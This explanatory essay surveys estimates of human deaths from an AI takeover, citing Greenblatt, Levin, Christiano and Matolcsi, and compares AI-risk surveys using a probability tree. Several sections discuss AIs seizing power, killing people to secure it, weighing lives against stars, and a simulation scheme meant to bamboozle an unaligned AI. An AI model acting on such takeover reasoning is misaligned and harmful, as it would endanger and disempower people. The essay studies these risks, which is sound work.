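| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
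|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| AIs that actively want to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% | small |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | not given | 5% | 25% |

Deaths from the takeover itself include those caused by other AIs' failed attempts and by killings that help an AI keep power it has just won. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. More people would probably die if the AIs were only slightly stronger than humanity.

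The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he estimates that about 35 percent of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

This comes to about four billion deaths. The figure is an average over very different outcomes, so it does not mean that Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill half of humanity.

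His estimates have changed a lot over the years. In a comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then lowered this to about 20 percent. After the 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25 to perhaps 35 percent.

### Levin's estimate

The writer John Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in the middle. He gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance that everyone dies or only a tiny group survives in something like a zoo. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it does take over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

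One of Levin's reasons is that people would resist desperately if the oceans were about to boil, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He doubts that an AI that cared enough about people to take over without bloodshed would then be willing to kill billions of them.

Levin also expects human defences to fail suddenly. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until there are too many patients, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Levin compares a war with a superintelligence to an airliner crash. About half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of those on board.

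The historical evidence for Levin's second argument is mixed. Most mass killings have left many survivors, often because the killers lacked the power to finish. An AI in full control would have that power, so the argument is stronger for a superintelligence than for an AI that had barely won. But a superintelligence could also stop people from fighting back without killing them, for example by disabling their weapons, which makes his first argument weaker in that case.

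The 89 percent also seems to leave out peaceful takeovers. It matches the result of counting only the 37 percent of cases in which more than 1 percent of people die, and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the middle group. If takeovers that killed hardly anyone added 10 percentage points, the expected share of people who die after a takeover would be about 70 percent.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

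Greenblatt assumes that an AI with slight concern for people would give up a tiny share of its resources, however rich it was. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that weak preferences often work differently. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit money on apples.

Another reader of Redwood Research's notes gave an example of how delay could outweigh an AI's concern for human lives. Suppose an AI counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing everyone would then be as bad for it as losing about 8 million stars, so it would leave us the Sun. But a year's delay would make it lose three galaxies, or about 300 billion stars if those galaxies were like ours. It would therefore wait at most about 14 minutes to save us, and would let us die if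 moving everyone into shelters took a month.

Greenblatt replies that people often care about how they treat others, not only about what they end up with. Even someone who usually tries to maximise total happiness probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI would have no reason to spare us if it cared only about the final arrangement of matter.

The AI would also have to care about the people who are already alive. An AI might want humans to exist but be satisfied with imitations that need fewer resources, or prefer happier or cleverer humans of its own design. Christiano thinks this is less likely if the AI wants to help people, since someone who tried to help an animal and saw that it hated the help would normally try something else. Models might also learn from human writing that it is wrong to harm anyone who already exists. An AI with that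 rule would leave existing people alone even if it thought the matter in their bodies could be put to better use.

An AI's slight concern for people might not last as it became more intelligent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, expects that a very powerful mind would reject ideas like kindness after examining them closely. It might decide, for example, that beings alive now matter no more than the better ones it could create. Christiano regards this as a claim about anyone who thinks for a long time, and he doesn't expect people who do so to give up nearly all their kindness.

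Humans are the only example we have of intelligent beings with this much power over weaker ones, and the record is not very comforting. Christiano thinks people devote more than a millionth of their resources to the interests of weaker creatures, which is far more than an AI would need to keep us alive. Yet hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge and harmless animal, less than 30 years after Europeans discovered it in 1741. Many other species have died out even though saving them would have taken very few resources. Greenblatt acknowledges that human organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities, though he thinks AIs might be better at it.

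### Deals with distant or simulated agents

An AI that didn't care about us might still spare us if somebody else would reward it for doing so. In the simplest version, the AI keeps humans alive because it might one day meet aliens who would trade something for them. The more complicated version is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do, and act as if they had made a deal.

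Matolcsi's proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* works like this:

1. Some civilisation like ours succeeds in building an AI that shares its values, and gains a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of worlds that are about to build advanced AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI.
3. If an AI takes over a simulated world and leaves the people there alive and free, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a computer to run on.
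4. An AI that takes over our world cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it spares us in case it is.

If sparing people meant giving up one planet, it would be a good bet for the AI whenever it estimated the chance of being in such a simulation at more than 1 in 11. The AI would actually lose more than that because of the delay, but Matolcsi thinks the winners could offer more in return. He expects enough people to care about saving others that they would give up a ten-millionth of everything they controlled.

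In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares criticises the broader hope that an AI would leave us a few stars for such reasons. Matolcsi reports three of his objections to proposals like this one. First, humanity may be so likely to fail that hardly any versions of us succeed. If success took 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, all the matter the winners owned would be worth less than a tenth of a star to an AI in our position. Second, the winners would have to guess what an unknown AI wanted. Third, they might prefer to use their resources for something else.

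Matolcsi answers that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, including ones that took a different path 200 years ago, and some of those may be much better prepared. The winners could learn what the AI wanted by observing it in the simulation, and only a few of them would have to reward it. But he accepts that an AI might ignore the whole idea, as many shrewd people would, or think of so many possible simulators that it couldn't tell what they wanted. His proposal also wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons if it needed them to win.

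A distant buyer also might not want living people. Some aliens might prefer an exact record of our brains, which an AI could store without feeding anyone and later sell to almost any buyer. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death.

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on these deals. In later comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to save us at about 35 percent. He gave 75 percent for the chance that trade would give them enough reason, provided they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent, close to his original 85. Without trade it would be only 35 percent, and with the same allowance for failure as before, slight concern would save people from industrial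 expansion in about 28 percent of cases, compared with nearly 70 in the original estimate. Nobody has any evidence of such a deal or a way to test whether an AI would honour one, so most of the hope in this estimate has a very uncertain basis.

### How the survivors would live

An AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive but leave them little else. Redwood Research notes that an AI could boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters. It might also upload people, which means scanning their brains and running them as computer programs. Uploading might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with perhaps a billionth for preserving the Earth. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking about it. Many people would probably object, and some religious people might prefer to die.

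Even if the AIs left people alive on a healthy Earth, people would have lost control of their future. The AIs would decide how much land and energy people had, and whether to keep supplying them. Some critics fear that an AI that cared about people in the wrong way could treat them so badly that death would be better, and people would be unable to stop it.

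## How published estimates differ and which assumptions move them

Published estimates of the danger from AI range from well under 1 percent to near certainty. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. One forecaster may be estimating the risk of deaths while another is estimating the risk of losing political control, and the periods they consider range from three years to a thousand.

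### What the surveys measure

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts, which published its fourth in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5 percent the year before. The average was higher, at 18.3 percent, because some respondents gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more. Respondents answered in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

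The question behind this result covers disempowerment as well as extinction, but people often retell the result as a forecast of extinction alone. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a researcher from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute describes it as roughly a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all". A respondent who answered 10 percent but thought disempowerment four times as likely as extinction would put the chance of extinction at only 2 percent.

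The Forecasting Research Institute asks more directly about deaths. Its panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. The institute's 2022 tournament is now mainly of historical interest because its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table compares these results with a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk.

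| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
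| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |

In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction from AI. They also considered other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters.

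Lowering the death toll that counts as a catastrophe changes the estimates even more. In 2026 the institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. For a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity by the same date, the figure was 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. A low threshold also makes *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sound more alarming than it is. Its 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but their examples of a catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

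Estimates also depend on who answers. People who attend a summit on existential risk have usually already decided that the risk is serious, though one attendee put extinction below 10 percent and was more worried about disempowerment. AI Impacts has a broader sample, but only about 10 percent of the researchers it invited responded, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Two smaller surveys from the autumn of 2026 found similar disagreement. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 researchers in one survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a survey of 50 Nordic experts, in which three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent,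 while others called the risk low or refused to guess.

Wording can also change the answers. AI Impacts' respondents thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the 2023 survey framed the question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics in general that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are.

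AI systems do not provide a useful second opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question, and their median answer was also 10 percent. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published surveys.

### Estimates from individuals

Several researchers gave much higher figures in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*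 (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI had put the risk at 70 percent within three years. His figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so someone who expects governments to act could accept his reasoning and still give a far lower number.

Barnett puts the chance of extinction directly caused by misaligned AI at about 5 percent. The estimate excludes disempowerment, mass death that leaves survivors, and anything people do with AI that obeys them, so it is compatible with the much higher probability he gives to wages falling below subsistence.

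In 2023, Christiano gave a 22 percent chance that AI systems would eventually take over, and a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 points, and the rest came from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism during a period of rapid change. These figures may no longer reflect his views. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

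### The missing question about starvation

None of these estimates gives a separate chance that people starve because they have lost their wages. A famine could count as a catastrophe under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition only if it killed enough people within five years and forecasters agreed that AI had caused it. A slow rise in deaths among poor people over several decades would not count.

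Two questions partly address the political half of the problem, though neither measures how many people would go hungry. About 70 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said that growing inequality caused by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. If AI progress is rapid, the institute's median expert sees roughly a 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

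### A simple probability tree

A probability tree can combine the two dangers. Suppose full automation has arrived, and let mass death mean that more than a tenth of humanity dies as a result within the next 50 years. The tree has four inputs:

- t is the chance that AI systems take over.
- d is the chance of mass death if they do.
- k is the chance that people keep control of how wealth is shared, if there is no takeover.
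- m is the chance of mass death if they lose that control.

The total is:

P(mass death) = t × d + (1 − t) × (1 − k) × m

The tree assumes that nobody dies on this scale if people avoid a takeover and keep control of distribution. The inputs below are invented to represent an optimist and a pessimist. The last two columns show how each person's total changes if they adopt the other's value for that input alone.

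| Input | Optimist | Pessimist | Optimist's new total | Pessimist's new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (t) | 5% | 50% | 10.1% | 18.3% |
| Mass death after takeover (d) | 20% | 80% | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| People keep control of distribution (k) | 95% | 50% | 3.4% | 40.8% |
| Mass death if they lose it (m) | 5% | 30% | 2.4% | 41.3% |
| **Total with no change** | **1.2%** | **47.5%** | | |

The optimist's total consists of 1 percent from takeover (0.05 × 0.20) and about 0.2 percent from politics (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05). Changing the chance of takeover affects this total most, raising it about eightfold. For the pessimist, the two takeover inputs matter about equally, and changing either one cuts the total by more than half.

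Changing inputs in pairs separates the effect of AI goals from that of politics more clearly. Combining the optimist's view of takeover with the pessimist's view of politics gives about 15 percent, nearly all of it from scenarios that involve no misaligned AI. The opposite combination gives about 40 percent.

Christiano's figures can be put into the same form. He gives a 22 percent chance of takeover and an 11 percent chance of a takeover that causes mass death, so d is 50 percent. He also gives a 9 percent chance of mass death without a takeover. Dividing that by the 78 percent chance of no takeover makes mass death about 11.5 percent likely in those cases, compared with 15 percent for the pessimist and 0.25 percent for the optimist. But Christiano was thinking largely of war and terrorism, which this tree leaves out and which could kill people even in a country that shared its wealth fairly.

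### How much abundance changes the result

Abundance affects the tree through m, because it makes people cheaper to feed. Suppose m has two parts. The first is the chance that whoever controls the wealth would let people die even if saving them cost almost nothing. The second is the chance that they would refuse because of the cost, and it rises by 5 percentage points for every 1 percent of output needed to give everyone a healthy diet. At ten times today's output, the diet would take 0.6 percent, so the second part is 3 points. That leaves 2 points for the first part in the optimist's estimate of m and 27 in the pessimist's.

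| World output | Cost of feeding everyone, as share of output | Optimist's total | Pessimist's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6% | 2.5% | 54.3% |
| 10 times today's | 0.6% | 1.2% | 47.5% |
| 100 times today's | 0.06% | 1.1% | 46.8% |
| 1,000 times today's | 0.006% | 1.1% | 46.8% |

The first tenfold rise in output halves the optimist's risk and lowers the pessimist's by almost 7 percentage points. The next hundredfold rise barely changes either. The factor of 5 is invented, but a different factor would give the same pattern, because a cost of 0.6 percent can't fall much further. Whether someone expects AI to make the world 20 or 200 times richer should therefore barely affect their estimate of the risk of mass death, though how much they trust AI systems or governments could easily change it.

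### Limits of the exercise

The inputs to the tree are guesses, and there are no past cases to check them against. Greenblatt and Levin, for example, both thought carefully about deaths after a takeover and reached very different figures.

The branches also affect each other. Rapid AI progress would bring abundance sooner, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts think it would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. A coup by a small group could also make a later takeover by AI systems easier. The inputs to an estimate can be linked too. If the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right about takeover, averaging their inputs gives a 27.5 percent chance of takeover and a 50 percent chance of mass death after one, or about 14 percent for both. Averaging their results, 1 percent and 40 percent, gives 20.5 percent. The second method is correct because, if the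 pessimist is right, takeover is both more likely and more deadly.

Many forecasts depend on an unstated assumption about how people will respond to the dangers of AI. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. A reader of Hanania's essay argued that a low forecast is a poor argument against regulation if the forecaster assumed there would be regulation.

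People also disagree about what AI should be compared with. Those who start from earlier technologies, or from the many failed predictions of human extinction, begin with a very low estimate, while those who start from what happened to other species when humans became more capable begin with a high one. Neither comparison is obviously wrong, and the choice between them can affect the final estimate more than any later evidence.

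The Forecasting Research Institute had sceptical and worried forecasters discuss AI risk at length to test how far evidence could narrow their disagreement. Their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points, and neither group moved much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that learning the answer to one of the most important short-term questions they identified would be expected to close only about 1 point of that gap. The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years, with the median sceptic giving a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried forecaster giving 40 percent.
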